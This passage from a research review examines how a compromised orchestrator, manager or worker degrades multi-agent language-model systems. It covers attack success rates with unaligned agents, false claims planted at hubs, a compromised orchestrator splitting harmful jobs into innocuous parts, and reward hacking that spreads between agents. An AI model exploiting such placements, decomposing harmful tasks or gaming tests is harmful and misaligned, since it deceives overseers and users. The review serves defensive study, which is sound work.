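Compromising a third worker under the same manager has no further effect, because two already decide that manager's vote. With averaging, by contrast, each compromised worker has the same effect wherever it is in the tree.

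Each extra level reduces the minimum share of workers an attacker needs to gain control. With groups of three, the number needed doubles at each level while the total number of workers triples, so it goes from 4 of 9 to 8 of 27 to 16 of 81. But random placement also becomes much less likely to succeed. If an attacker compromises eight of 27 workers at random, the chance that they are in controlling positions is about one in a thousand. An attacker who can see how the orchestrator assigns workers to managers is therefore far more dangerous than one who can't.

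*Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2018) uses the same three groups of three as an example and shows that the smallest controlling group in such trees can grow as slowly as n^0.63, where *n* is the number of voters. It also proves that this group can't be smaller than √n under any rule that gives every voter the same role. For nine workers that lower bound is three, so the tree is close to it.

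This minimum doesn't apply to uneven trees. Bartholdi and colleagues describe 1,000 voters in three groups, two of which have one member each. Together, those two voters can outvote the other 998. An orchestrator might easily create a similar imbalance by giving one manager a single worker and another a dozen.

An attacker can also mix levels. Two compromised managers control the tree, and so does one manager with two workers under another.

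### Voters who never change their minds

In a layered vote, agents don't reconsider their votes, so a compromised worker differs from an honest one only in voting wrongly every time instead of one time in ten. *The role of inflexible minorities in the breaking of democratic opinion dynamics* (Galam and Jacobs, 2007) studies a process closer to a debate. Agents meet in random groups of three, and everyone adopts their group's majority opinion except the "inflexibles", whose opinions are fixed. The agents then regroup and repeat the process.

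If all the inflexibles are on one side and make up more than about 17% of the population, that side eventually wins everyone over, whatever the others believed at the start. A smaller share has only a limited effect if the flexible agents start out right. If one agent in 13 inflexibly holds the wrong opinion, the formula puts that opinion's final share at 8.5%, hardly more than the inflexible agent's own 7.7%. With two in 13 it settles at 21%, and with three in 13 it reaches 100%.

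The formula describes a large population, so a group of 13 would vary around these figures and might occasionally tip by chance. Even so, the result differs sharply from plain averaging, where one fixed-opinion agent is enough. Takeover by inflexibles can also be slow. Galam and Jacobs find that inflexibles need 15 rounds to gain a majority when they are 20% of the population and everyone else starts on the other side.

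### The assumptions behind each ranking

The table orders the three positions from most to least damaging. For votes, "error" means the rise in the chance of being wrong.

| How the tree works | Error in the orchestrator's result | Average error of honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way talk, λ below 0.25 | Orchestrator, manager, worker | Orchestrator, manager, worker |
| Two-way talk, λ above 0.25 | Orchestrator, manager, worker | Manager, orchestrator, worker |
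| Reports up only | Orchestrator, manager, worker | Worker, manager, orchestrator |
| Instructions down only | Orchestrator; the others have no effect | Orchestrator, manager, worker |
| Majority votes | Orchestrator, manager, worker | Worker, manager, orchestrator |

The tree's structure determines which agents can do the most damage to the orchestrator's result. Everything a worker contributes reaches the orchestrator through its manager, so a worker cannot do more damage than its own manager could, however persuasive it is. It can, however, do more damage than a different manager. Suppose reports only travel up, λ is 0.2, and the orchestrator gives one manager 80% of its attention and the other two 10% each. A compromised worker under the first manager then moves the result by 0.17, while a compromised manager with 10% of the attention moves it by 0.08. If a worker had a direct channel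 to the orchestrator, its own manager's influence would no longer limit the damage it could do.

How the positions rank by damage to the honest agents depends mainly on the direction information travels. The truth weight determines which position ranks first only when information travels both ways, and in that case the managers' obedience to the orchestrator matters as much as the evidence.

The method of combining reports hardly changes the order, but it does change the kind of damage. An averaging orchestrator with one compromised manager leans towards the wrong answer every time, by 0.27 at λ = 0.2. That may never be enough to change a yes-or-no decision, though it would spoil a cost estimate. A voting orchestrator with 90% accurate workers gives a completely right answer about 94 times in 100 and a completely wrong one otherwise, and a reader can't tell which from the answer alone.

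## Experiments that compromise different positions in groups of language-model agents

In the 13-agent tree, a compromised orchestrator does the most damage to the final result, followed by a manager and then a worker. To test that order on language models, researchers have to move the compromised agent while keeping the group the same. Few have done this. More have compared different group structures, keeping the fault in one place within each study. Their results seem to contradict one another, partly because the studies put the fault in different places.

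### One unaligned agent in each role

The clearest test is in an appendix to *Train Locally, Learn Together*, a paper mainly about training groups of agents without a central computer. The researchers built two groups of four agents from the open model Qwen3-8B, with different instructions for each role. In the hierarchy, three analyzers work on a question separately, and a synthesizer compares their analyses and decides the answer. In the chain, a solver answers the question, a verifier looks for errors, a corrector repairs them and a decider issues the final answer. Every agent sees the user's question.

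The researchers compromised an agent by swapping its model for a version that seldom refuses harmful requests, while keeping its role instructions. They gave each group 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set. The attack success rate in this study is the share of requests for which a separate classifier judged the final answer harmful. None of the groups had extra training at this point.

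| Group | Compromised agents | Harmful final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | None | 19.5% |
| Hierarchy | Analyzer 1 | 27.0% |
| Hierarchy | Analyzer 2 | 22.6% |
| Hierarchy | Analyzer 3 | 25.8% |
| Hierarchy | Synthesizer | 52.8% |
| Hierarchy | All four | 73.0% |
| Chain | None | 17.6% |
| Chain | Solver | 42.8% |
| Chain | Verifier | 19.5% |
| Chain | Corrector | 20.8% |
| Chain | Decider | 18.9% |
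| Chain | Verifier and corrector | 22.0% |
| Chain | Verifier and decider | 25.2% |
| Chain | Verifier, corrector and decider | 40.9% |
| Chain | All four | 54.7% |

Each setup ran only once, and with 159 requests a gap of a few percentage points can easily arise by chance, so the researchers do not rank the small differences. Compromising the verifier led to only three more harmful answers than the chain gave with no agent compromised. Compromising the synthesizer added 53 and compromising the solver added 40, and these increases are too large to attribute to chance.

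The hierarchy's results agree with those from the tree and from the position experiment by Abedini and colleagues, where attacks from the hub succeeded most often. On a scale from no agents compromised to all four compromised, compromising one analyzer moves the result about a tenth of the way on average, and compromising the synthesizer moves it 62% of the way. A fixed-opinion orchestrator would move it the whole way, but the unaligned synthesizer has only stopped refusing, and it still reads three analyses from agents that often refuse.

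The results for the chain are harder to reconcile with the models. The decider issues the result, yet compromising it added only two harmful answers. Perhaps an agent that no longer refuses, but has no harmful goal of its own, passes on a refusal that earlier agents wrote. The solver has more influence because it writes the draft that the others edit. When the solver was compromised, the three aligned agents after it failed to stop many of its harmful answers.

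Adding agents didn't reduce the damage. In chains of two to seven agents, a compromised solver raised the rate by between 14 and 32 percentage points. In hierarchies of three to eight agents, a compromised synthesizer raised it by between 23 and 33 points. Neither increase rose or fell steadily with the number of agents. The increase was larger with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, where compromising the solver in the four-agent chain raised the rate from 13.8% to 48.4%.

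Compromising the synthesizer, the agent at the top of the hierarchy, made little difference on two other sets of harmful requests, however. These tests measured whether the group complied with a request at all. The hierarchy complied with 87% of StrongReject requests and 89% of JailbreakBench requests when no agent was compromised, and with 88% and 89% when the synthesizer was. A single aligned agent working alone complied with 59% and 44%, so on these tests, arranging uncompromised agents in a hierarchy increased compliance more than compromising the synthesizer did.

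### Errors that start at the hub or at a leaf

*From Spark to Fire* varies where an error starts without altering the models. The researchers used two star-shaped systems of four agents, built with the software frameworks LangGraph and CrewAI. They planted one false claim in the instructions of either the hub or a leaf, and tracked which agents repeated it or relied on it. The infection rate was 100% in both systems when the claim started at the hub, compared with 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI when it started at a leaf.

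Those leaf figures are oddly low, since the leaf itself makes up 25% of a group of four. If the rate is the share of agents that adopted the claim, as it is elsewhere in the paper, then in many runs even the leaf with the planted claim can't have adopted it. In the LangGraph system, the hub chooses which worker acts next, so a leaf may not get a turn. The leaf might therefore spread the claim less partly because it seldom speaks, and an attacker at a leaf that the hub consults often could achieve higher rates.

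The paper models the spread as an infection. An agent either holds the false claim or doesn't, and sᵢ is the probability that agent *i* holds it:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Πⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

Here δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round, and β is the chance that it picks the claim up from one neighbour that holds it. The product Πⱼ runs over all the agents that *i* reads, and gives the chance that none of them passes the claim on. While few agents hold the claim, the part in square brackets is close to β times the sum of the neighbours' probabilities. The claim then grows if

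β × ρ(A) > δ

The table A has a 1 wherever one agent reads another. Its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how quickly something multiplies if every agent keeps passing it to all its readers. For five agents, ρ(A) is 4 if every agent reads every other and 2 in a star.

To estimate β and δ, the researchers followed a random codeword through groups of five agents for five rounds. In the star, β was 0.67 and δ was 0. In the fully connected group, β was 0.37 and δ was 0.025. The left side of the condition is therefore 1.34 for the star and 1.48 for the fully connected group, both far above δ. Agents may have kept the codeword because it gave them nothing to disprove, but δ was also no higher than 0.02 in traces of real attacks. If agents almost never drop a claim, nearly any network with two-way links meets the condition, so the condition is of little use for distinguishing safe networks from dangerous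 ones.

The condition is also misleading for a one-way chain. Messages never return to an earlier agent, so ρ(A) is zero and the condition predicts no growth. But the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the chain, because an error can spread down a chain without multiplying, as long as each agent passes it on.

The same mathematics can rank starting points. The principal eigenvector of A scores each agent by how strongly an error there feeds the fastest-growing pattern. In a four-agent star, the hub's score is √3, or about 1.7, times a leaf's. The measured hub-to-leaf ratios were 6.3 in CrewAI and 10.3 in LangGraph, so the theory correctly ranks the hub first but greatly underestimates the gap.

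A reviewer in the group did not reliably stop the claim from spreading. When the claim started with the first agent in a chain or the hub in a star, it reached every agent in five of the six frameworks the researchers tested, including some with a reviewer or quality-assurance role.

Hubs also seem to spread errors that nobody planted. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) had six language-model agents discuss 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, and modelled how unsupported claims passed between them. Networks dominated by hubs did worst, with an amplification factor of 1.45 (above 1, discussion increases hallucination) and a reproduction number of 1.21 (above 1, the spread can sustain itself). A defence that reduced trust in unreliable agents, checked claims against outside sources and isolated the worst agents cut these figures to 1.12 and 0.92. The paper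 calls the hub-dominated networks "scale-free", a term normally used for large networks. With six agents, it can't mean much more than that one or two of them have most of the links.

*ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with random faults. Every agent had the same chance of producing a random answer in each round, and the group took a majority vote after three rounds. Groups with more agents and more links kept more of their accuracy. The researchers then trained a language model to design networks that withstand these faults. With ten agents and ten links, its network gave every agent the same number of links, while the network from a rival method, G-Designer, had a central agent and some isolated ones. On hard mathematics problems, the evenly linked group kept 81% of its fault-free accuracy, averaged over fault rates from 0 to 100%, and the G-Designer group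 kept 49%. Better prompts probably explain some of that gap, because the researchers improved them only for the evenly linked group. In a separate example with identical prompts, a hierarchy withstood faults better than a centralised network with the same number of agents and links.

Because *ResMAS* ends with a vote, none of its agents has the power of a synthesizer or an orchestrator. Its results therefore cover how a hub spreads errors to other agents, but not the damage a compromised agent can do by writing the final answer itself.

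### Whole structures compared

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) suggests that hierarchies are the safest structure. The researchers took six published systems (two hierarchies, two flat groups and two chains) and made one agent in each faulty, either by rewriting its instructions or by inserting errors into its messages. The tasks were coding, arithmetic with hidden traps, translation and judging other models' answers. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in flat groups and 23.7% in chains. The order was the same for both models used, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, though both are now old.

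Huang and colleagues credit the agent at the top of the hierarchy, which sees several answers to the same sub-task and so has a chance to notice the bad one. That agent was always honest, however:

| Structure | System | Faulty agent | Agent that issues the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | MetaGPT | Code engineer | Test engineer |
| Chain | Self-collaboration | Coder | Tester |
| Flat | Camel | Assistant | User agent |
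| Flat | SPP | Programmer | AI assistant |
| Hierarchy | MAD, a debate | Debater | Judge |
| Hierarchy | AgentVerse | Solver | Critic |

The 5.5% loss is therefore the damage done by a faulty subordinate, which is comparable to an unaligned analyzer, not an unaligned synthesizer. A faulty judge could announce the wrong answer directly.

A side test on coding supports this reading, since the higher-ranking agent did more damage in both systems tested. In Camel, a "user" agent gives instructions and an "assistant" agent carries them out. The coding score was 25.3 with a faulty user agent and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. In MetaGPT, it was 22.0 with a faulty product manager, who sets the requirements, and 26.8 with a faulty coder. Neither system is one of the hierarchies, so the test doesn't show what a faulty judge or critic would do.

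The mix of tasks may also exaggerate the gap between structures. Self-collaboration and SPP did only the coding task, where faults caused the largest average loss, 22.6%, compared with 4.7% for translation. Depending on how the averages weight the tasks, this could make chains and flat groups look worse than hierarchies, which did all four tasks.

Faults sometimes improved results. Inserted errors improved the GPT-3.5 debate system's judgements of other models' answers by up to 12.1%. In one Camel run, the user agent spotted an inserted bug and asked for a correction, and the assistant's rewrite also fixed an older bug that neither agent had mentioned. Errors could also become obvious when there were too many of them. Three systems did better when the share of wrong lines in an affected message rose from 40% to 60%.

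Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, got a very different ranking when they disrupted the messages between agents but left the agents themselves uncompromised. Flat groups still completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for chains and 3.2% for hierarchies. The researchers made messages disappear, arrive late or incomplete, carry altered content, or repeat old information. They did nearly 16,000 runs, using three language models and 100 tasks that included online shopping and software repair.

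The labels "flat" and "hierarchical" mean something else here. The "hierarchical" group is one supervisor with one worker. The "flat" group is a chain of planner, worker, verifier and decision agent, in which the worker also sends its evidence directly to the decision agent. Neither group has two agents answering the same question.

Almost all of the flat group's advantage comes from that extra link. When the message passing on the worker's evidence was lost, the flat group's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the others'. When a fault occurred earlier, before the worker had produced evidence to send along both links, the difference was less than one point. Changing to the flat structure rescued between 19% and 27% of failed runs, whereas changing the language model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5%.

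The scoring behind the figures of around 3% was stricter than they suggest, because for some tasks a group that named the right answer still failed if the answer did not rest on the delivered evidence. That rule is more suitable for a user who needs to trust the answer than for one who only needs it to be correct.

A second chance to collect the evidence can make up for a lost result, as a second link can. In 110 runs of a website administration task, a chain or a hierarchy of agents lost a result while the worker was still browsing. Another table of data arrived later in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The 28 runs in which no later table arrived all failed.

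The extra link helped less when messages looked normal but had missing or altered content. More than half of the flat group's remaining failures gave no immediate warning, compared with about 18% of failures in the other two structures. Nearly all of these silent failures involved incomplete or altered content.

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) compared structures under a third kind of threat, in which a malicious user asks an honest group of agents to do something harmful. They mainly measured how often the group completed the harmful task, and found that no structure was safest everywhere. With GPT-4o agents on web-browsing tasks, the completion rate was 31% for a star, 16% for a chain and 7% for a fully connected group, compared with 10% for a single agent. On code-writing tasks, it was 42.5% for the chain, 20.6% for the fully connected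 group and 17.5% for the star.

One possible reason is that the structure determines how much of the request each agent sees. In the fully connected browsing group, every agent saw the whole objective, and the group refused 78% of harmful requests before doing anything. In the coding chain, each agent saw only the previous agent's output, and the figure was 8%. Hagag and colleagues stress that they can't separate this explanation from other differences between the tests. The choice of model could also matter more than the structure. GPT-5.4 completed no harmful coding tasks in any arrangement and at most 3% of the harmful browsing tasks.

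These results don't rank positions, since no member of the group was compromised. They may still be relevant to a compromised orchestrator, which instructs its workers much as a malicious user instructs the whole group. Such an orchestrator could split a harmful job into parts that each look harmless, and the workers' chance of refusing would depend on how much of the job they can see.

### Correcting errors between agents

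Huang and colleagues also tried two remedies. The "Challenger" adds a line of duty to every agent's instructions, allowing it to question what it receives. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that reads every message and corrects it before delivery. In the Self-collaboration chain, the coding score was 76.2 without faults:

| Type of fault | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
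| Faulty instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors inserted into messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

With faulty instructions, changing the wording and adding an Inspector agent together recovered 96.4% of the lost performance. The researchers tested this combination only on this chain and on Camel, and only with an honest Inspector. An agent that reads and rewrites every message has more influence than any hub, so a compromised Inspector could do more damage than the fault it was meant to catch.

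The correction layer in *From Spark to Fire* is a program that checks messages between the agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the record go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the program returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence. The program's three settings differ in which of the remaining claims it looks up.

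| Setting | Unsettled claims it looks up | Final result free of the planted error | Tokens per usable, clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages (for comparison) | – | 32% | 12,700 |
| Speed | None | 89% | 21,200 |
| Balanced | Those from agents that combine, summarise or decide | 93% | 30,800 |
| Strict | All | 94% | 57,600 |

Looking up only the central agents' claims came within one point of looking up everyone's and used about half as many tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The Speed setting, which does no lookups, was only four points behind, so most of the protection came from comparing claims with the record and holding back the bad ones. Lookups helped more in LangGraph's star, where checking the hub's unsettled claims raised the share of clean results from 58% to 86% under one type of attack.

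Blocking messages was essential to the defence. When the researchers kept the detection but removed the blocking, only 3.1% of runs ended clean, barely more than the 2.2% with no defence. The tests somewhat favoured the defence, because the attackers didn't adapt to it and it checked claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves. The Speed setting took about 150 seconds per usable, clean result, compared with 92 seconds when agents reviewed their own messages.

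A defender who controls the models can also retrain them. *Train Locally, Learn Together* reports that safety training for all four agents cut harmful answers from 52.8% to 26.4% in the hierarchy with an unaligned synthesizer, and from 42.8% to 25.2% in the chain with an unaligned solver. The defender doesn't have to know which agent is compromised but must be able to retrain it, so the method can't be used against an agent that belongs to someone else.

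A group can correct faulty evidence only if it still has a sound source. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues added a check that rejects incomplete or inconsistent evidence and requests it again. In their chain, all 18 runs failed without the check. With it, all 18 succeeded when the fault affected only the first delivery, but all 18 failed when it also affected the repeat deliveries. The flat group succeeded in both cases even without the check, because it had an extra link. When the fault affected that link too, the group failed every time, with or without the check.

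### Who is compromised, and what else reaches the decider

Much of the conflict between these studies comes from differences in which part of the group is faulty, whether the deciding agent receives rival answers to the same question, and whether the evidence can reach that agent by a second path.

| Study and structure | Faulty part | What else reaches the deciding agent | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
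| *Train Locally, Learn Together*, hierarchy | One analyzer | Two rival analyses | Small |
| *Train Locally, Learn Together*, hierarchy | Synthesizer | It is the deciding agent | Large |
| *Train Locally, Learn Together*, chain | Solver | Only work based on the solver's answer | Large |
| Huang and colleagues, hierarchies | Debater or solver | Rival answers | Small |
| Huang and colleagues, chains | Coder | Only work based on the coder's program | Large |
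| Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, hierarchy | Message with the evidence | Nothing | Nearly total |
| Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, flat group | Message with the evidence | The same evidence by another link | Much smaller |

If this explanation is right, a hierarchy with a single worker should be about as fragile as a chain, and the success rates of 3.2% and 3.3% support this. A hierarchy with several workers on the same question should withstand one bad worker but not a bad decision-maker, and the results for the analyzers and the synthesizer fit this prediction.

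A second path carries the same evidence again, so it helps if a message is lost or altered on the way. It would not help against a compromised worker, which would send the same false report down both links. Only an independent rival answer, or a fresh check of the source, can expose that worker. The flat group's 53.0% therefore doesn't show how well it would withstand a compromised member.

Several results are still hard to explain by position alone. The decider in the four-agent chain and the synthesizer in the hierarchy both issue the final answer after reading the work of aligned agents, yet compromising the decider gave 18.9% harmful answers and compromising the synthesizer gave 52.8%. This may be because the synthesizer has to write a new answer from three separate analyses, while the decider receives a draft that two other agents have already checked and repaired. If so, the damage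 depends on how much of the answer the compromised agent writes itself, which its place in the network doesn't show.

Camel is also hard to explain. Flat groups like Camel lost less than half as much as chains did, but we would expect Camel to be as fragile as a chain. Its assistant is the only agent that writes answers, so no rival answer reaches the user agent. The two agents talk back and forth, which gives them more chances to notice a mistake, but longer conversations didn't go with better results. After Huang and colleagues inserted errors, Camel runs that produced working code took 8.9 rounds on average, and runs that failed took 11.6.

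The software framework also matters. LangGraph and CrewAI both arrange their agents in a star, but when *From Spark to Fire* attacked them with more persuasive false claims, the error reached the final result in nearly every LangGraph run and only 42% of CrewAI runs. The paper attributes this difference to how each framework coordinates its agents and passes messages, which a diagram of the network doesn't show.

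It is also easy to find three questions that sort a handful of results after the fact, so a fair test of this account would make predictions first. If the account is right, making the judge faulty in the debate system should reduce performance by far more than 5.5%. Giving the supervisor in *When Messages Go Wrong* a second worker with its own access to the source should rescue many of the runs that failed when the evidence went missing. Both experiments would be cheap to run. A third experiment could compromise a manager with agents both above and below it. None of these studies did that, so the ranking for the middle of a hierarchy still rests on the mathematical models.

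## Where language-model agents depart from the averaging models

The averaging models assume that how far an agent shifts its opinion depends on who is speaking, not on what the speaker says. They also assume that a superior takes a weighted average of the reports it receives, that agents exchange only opinions, and that an agent follows the same rule whatever its role. The anchored version fits some recorded discussions well, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 test these assumptions more directly.

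### Good arguments against large majorities

If agents could tell good answers from bad ones, a compromised majority would matter much less than averaging implies. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report something like this in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. They had language-model agents answer school mathematics questions in groups of seven, up to six of them "malicious". Even with six, the groups answered between seven and nine questions out of ten correctly, depending on the network. By contrast, classical protocols in distributed computing reach a correct agreement only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty.

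However, the six "malicious" agents were weaker models rather than attackers. They ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, while the honest agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the prompts asked for a correct solution. Before any discussion, between 63% and 71% of the agents' answers were right. If six of the seven agents had been pushing wrong answers, at most 14% could have been right. The test also used only ten questions per subject, chosen to separate the stronger model from the weaker.

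The weaker model did much worse on a set of safety questions, where only 23% to 34% of first answers were acceptable. The position of the one strong agent mattered a great deal here. Groups got nine out of ten questions right when it was the hub of a star, but only one when it was a leaf. A fully connected group got eight right and a chain got two. In the fully connected group, the share of agents with an acceptable answer rose from 27% to 74%, far more than we would expect if the strong agent had only the same influence as each of the other six. The weaker agents could apparently recognise a better answer, at least when no agent was set on defending the worse one.

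A second experiment shows how much the results depend on the way agreement is measured. Zheng and colleagues used two Llama models, and this time exactly one agent in seven started with the right answer. A small classifier estimated each agent's confidence from the model's internal activations, and agents could adopt the answer of a more confident neighbour. The group's answer was the one whose supporters had the highest average confidence, with ties broken by the number of supporters. Groups scored 100% in every network under this rule, even though only two of the seven agents in the star with a weak hub ended up with the right answer. The perfect score therefore reflects the classifier's ability to pick out the right agent rather than agreement among the agents. When GPT agents stated their own confidence instead, the same kind of star answered only two out of ten safety questions correctly.

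Language models often switch to a wrong answer when other models unanimously support it. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, gave Llama-3.1-8B 400 humanities questions that it could answer confidently on its own, together with arguments from three other models for the same wrong answer. It switched to a wrong answer on 76% of the questions when the arguments came in the user's message, and on 98% when they came as the output of a tool. Deliberately weak arguments were just as effective when presented as tool output. In the user's message, three unlabelled arguments changed 36% of the answers, and adding a statement that all three agreed raised this to 81%.

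The share of changed answers jumped as the number of wrong peers grew. With four peers in the user's message, three wrong ones changed 13% of the answers and four changed 80%. When the peers appeared as tool output, two wrong ones changed 12% and three changed 77%. Averaging could also produce this kind of jump, since an opinion can rise steadily until it passes the point where the answer flips. But the averaging models give each pair of agents a fixed influence weight, and here the influence of the same words depended on where they appeared in the prompt.

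When one of three peers argued for the right answer, the rate of switching fell from 76% to 5% if the peers' answers appeared in the user's message, and from 98% to 44% if they appeared as tool output. Stating the right answer without an argument produced 80% to 90% of that reduction, so the model's switching seems to have depended mostly on how many peers gave each answer.

These results come from a small model that had to answer without reasoning first, and other models of similar size behaved very differently. With the arguments in the user's message, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer on 8% of questions and Mistral-7B on 87%. Larger models also conform less. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed to a wrong answer 7.1% of the time when none of their seven peers backed the right one, and 0.2% of the time when five did. For models with at most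 4 billion parameters, the rate was 27.8% when no peers backed the right answer and still 25.2% when two did, but fell to 3.5% with four.

Averaging also treats right and wrong neighbours alike, but *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) finds that unanimous wrong peers turn right answers wrong much more readily than unanimous right peers correct wrong ones. Asking models to reason step by step did not reliably help. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) counts 2,677 recorded runs of ordinary group work in which the group settled on its answer in a flawed way, and in 1,053 of them agents had treated agreement itself as evidence.

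In a hierarchy, this makes a lone compromised worker less dangerous if honest workers answer the same question. It increases the danger from workers when most of them share an error, for example because they read the same forged document. If each worker has a different part of the task, no honest worker gives the manager an answer that contradicts the compromised one.

A compromised agent at the top or middle of the hierarchy is more dangerous than in the averaging models, because a worker often hears only from its manager. When a user asserted a wrong answer to Llama-3.1-8B, with no peers involved, the model changed its answer on 44% of the questions. A compromised manager writing to a small, cheap worker is in much the same position as that user.

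### What superiors do with reports

An orchestrator or manager is supposed to judge the reports it receives. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight language models do this, using more than 12,000 runs. The researchers wrote the subordinates' material in advance, changed one thing about it while keeping the rest of the case the same, and compared the superior's output. The cases came from scientific peer review, the US Supreme Court and UK parliamentary inquiries.

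The peer-review test had two levels of superior. An area chair read a paper, four reviews and the authors' reply, then made a recommendation. A program chair read all of that plus the recommendation, then decided whether to accept the paper. In the control arm, three detailed reviews argued for the real conference's decision and one vague review argued against it. In the adversarial arm, three vague reviews argued against the real decision and one detailed review argued for it. A chair that weighed arguments should often have sided with the detailed review.

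In the adversarial arm, program chairs followed the vague majority in 48% of decisions, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3. Following it meant disagreeing with the real decision, which models that saw only the paper did 31% of the time, so the vague reviews account for about 17 percentage points. They did not increase Claude Opus 5's rate of disagreement. Removing the numerical scores hardly changed the result, which suggests that the chairs were responding to the reviewers' recommendations. When there were two reviews on each side, though, chairs favoured the detailed pair more than their reading of the paper alone would predict.

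Telling the chairs to weigh evidence rather than count votes reduced the rate at which they followed the majority to 28%. In the control arm, it also lowered their agreement with a well-argued majority from 99% to 91%.

The second level of review added almost nothing, since program chairs agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 adversarial cases. Both chairs read the same files, so they would often have agreed even if the program chair did not defer to the area chair. Still, an orchestrator that so rarely overrules an honest manager is unlikely to protect much against a compromised one. This makes a compromised agent in the middle of the hierarchy more dangerous, though Xie and colleagues never tested a hostile area chair.

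Superiors did far better with errors they could check. In the court test, one side's lawyer misstated a procedural fact, such as what the lower court had decided, while the case record stayed correct. The false statement got into only 2.9% of rulings. The models may have remembered some of these cases instead of checking the record, but the result suggests that a worker can do less harm with a false claim if the orchestrator has access to the source.

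In the parliamentary test, witnesses attached two limitations to a claim, such as a small sample or a short time period, and a committee chair wrote a report. When chairs cited such a claim, they dropped both limitations 47% of the time, with individual models ranging from 20% to 65%. These rates are uncertain, because three human readers given a sample of the reports put the overall rate anywhere from 14% to 85%. If the pattern is real, it makes the bottom of a hierarchy more dangerous even when workers are honest, because a worker's correct warning that its evidence is weak may never reach the user. Wang and Mannby's subagents lost signs of forgery in much the same way.

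Influence also runs downwards when a manager can reject work. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, had two kinds of five-agent team write market reports on the same 43 laptops. The teams had the same roles, tools, data and models, and differed only in whether the manager could send work back for revision, up to twice, or could only comment on it.

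A panel of five language models rated reports slightly more useful when the manager could not demand revisions (4.72 out of 5, versus 4.62 when it could). Reports from teams whose manager had this power also contained 53% more hedging words, such as "may" and "could". The extra hedging appeared only after the first draft. When told to revise, the writer typically kept 88% of its text and softened the claims.

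In an averaging model, pressure from a manager pulls a worker's opinion towards the manager's. Here it mostly made the worker sound less sure of what it had already written. An honest manager that can only say a report isn't good enough may therefore do little to correct a bad worker. A compromised manager might be able to make a worker sound less sure of a true finding by repeatedly sending it back, without arguing that it is false. That would be another reason to worry about compromised agents in the middle of the hierarchy, but it is a guess, since none of these managers was compromised.

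The quality difference is also uncertain. Two people who compared 20 pairs of reports preferred the team without revision power in 21 of 39 choices, which is close to chance. The hedging result is firmer because it comes from counting words. The experiment doesn't show whether managers can catch factual errors, because 85 of the 86 reports stated every listed specification correctly.

### Cheating that spreads by example

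A compromised agent may change what other agents do without changing what they believe. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong value, so a correct solution would fail it. They were instructed not to write special code just to pass a test, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task honestly.

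Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of everyone's earlier submissions, with each submission labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The jump from 7% to 94% isn't all due to the teammate. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and that sentence alone led 30 of 68 solitary agents to cheat. But in a later experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, the cheating rate rose from 44% with none to 96% with one.

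The spread of cheating also looks more like infection than averaging, because one exposure was nearly enough. The cheater didn't have to persuade anyone, since 53 of 84 agents cheated when it recommended its method in the team chat and 54 of 84 cheated when it said nothing. An honest agent's warning in the chat cut the number to 18.

Cheating was much harder to stop once a cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabeled in the record, but 82% did if the record marked it as accepted. Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected cheats in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it, and that a rejected one still shows them how.

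Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one cheater's influence could spread. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they posted warnings, it reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Vaid randomly assigned only the planted cheater's neighbours, so that gap could partly reflect other differences between the agents. The smaller experiments, which did control what each agent saw, found an effect in the same direction.

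The habit didn't always last. Agents that stayed in the same conversation after seeing an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the 256-agent networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so other kinds of misconduct may spread less easily.

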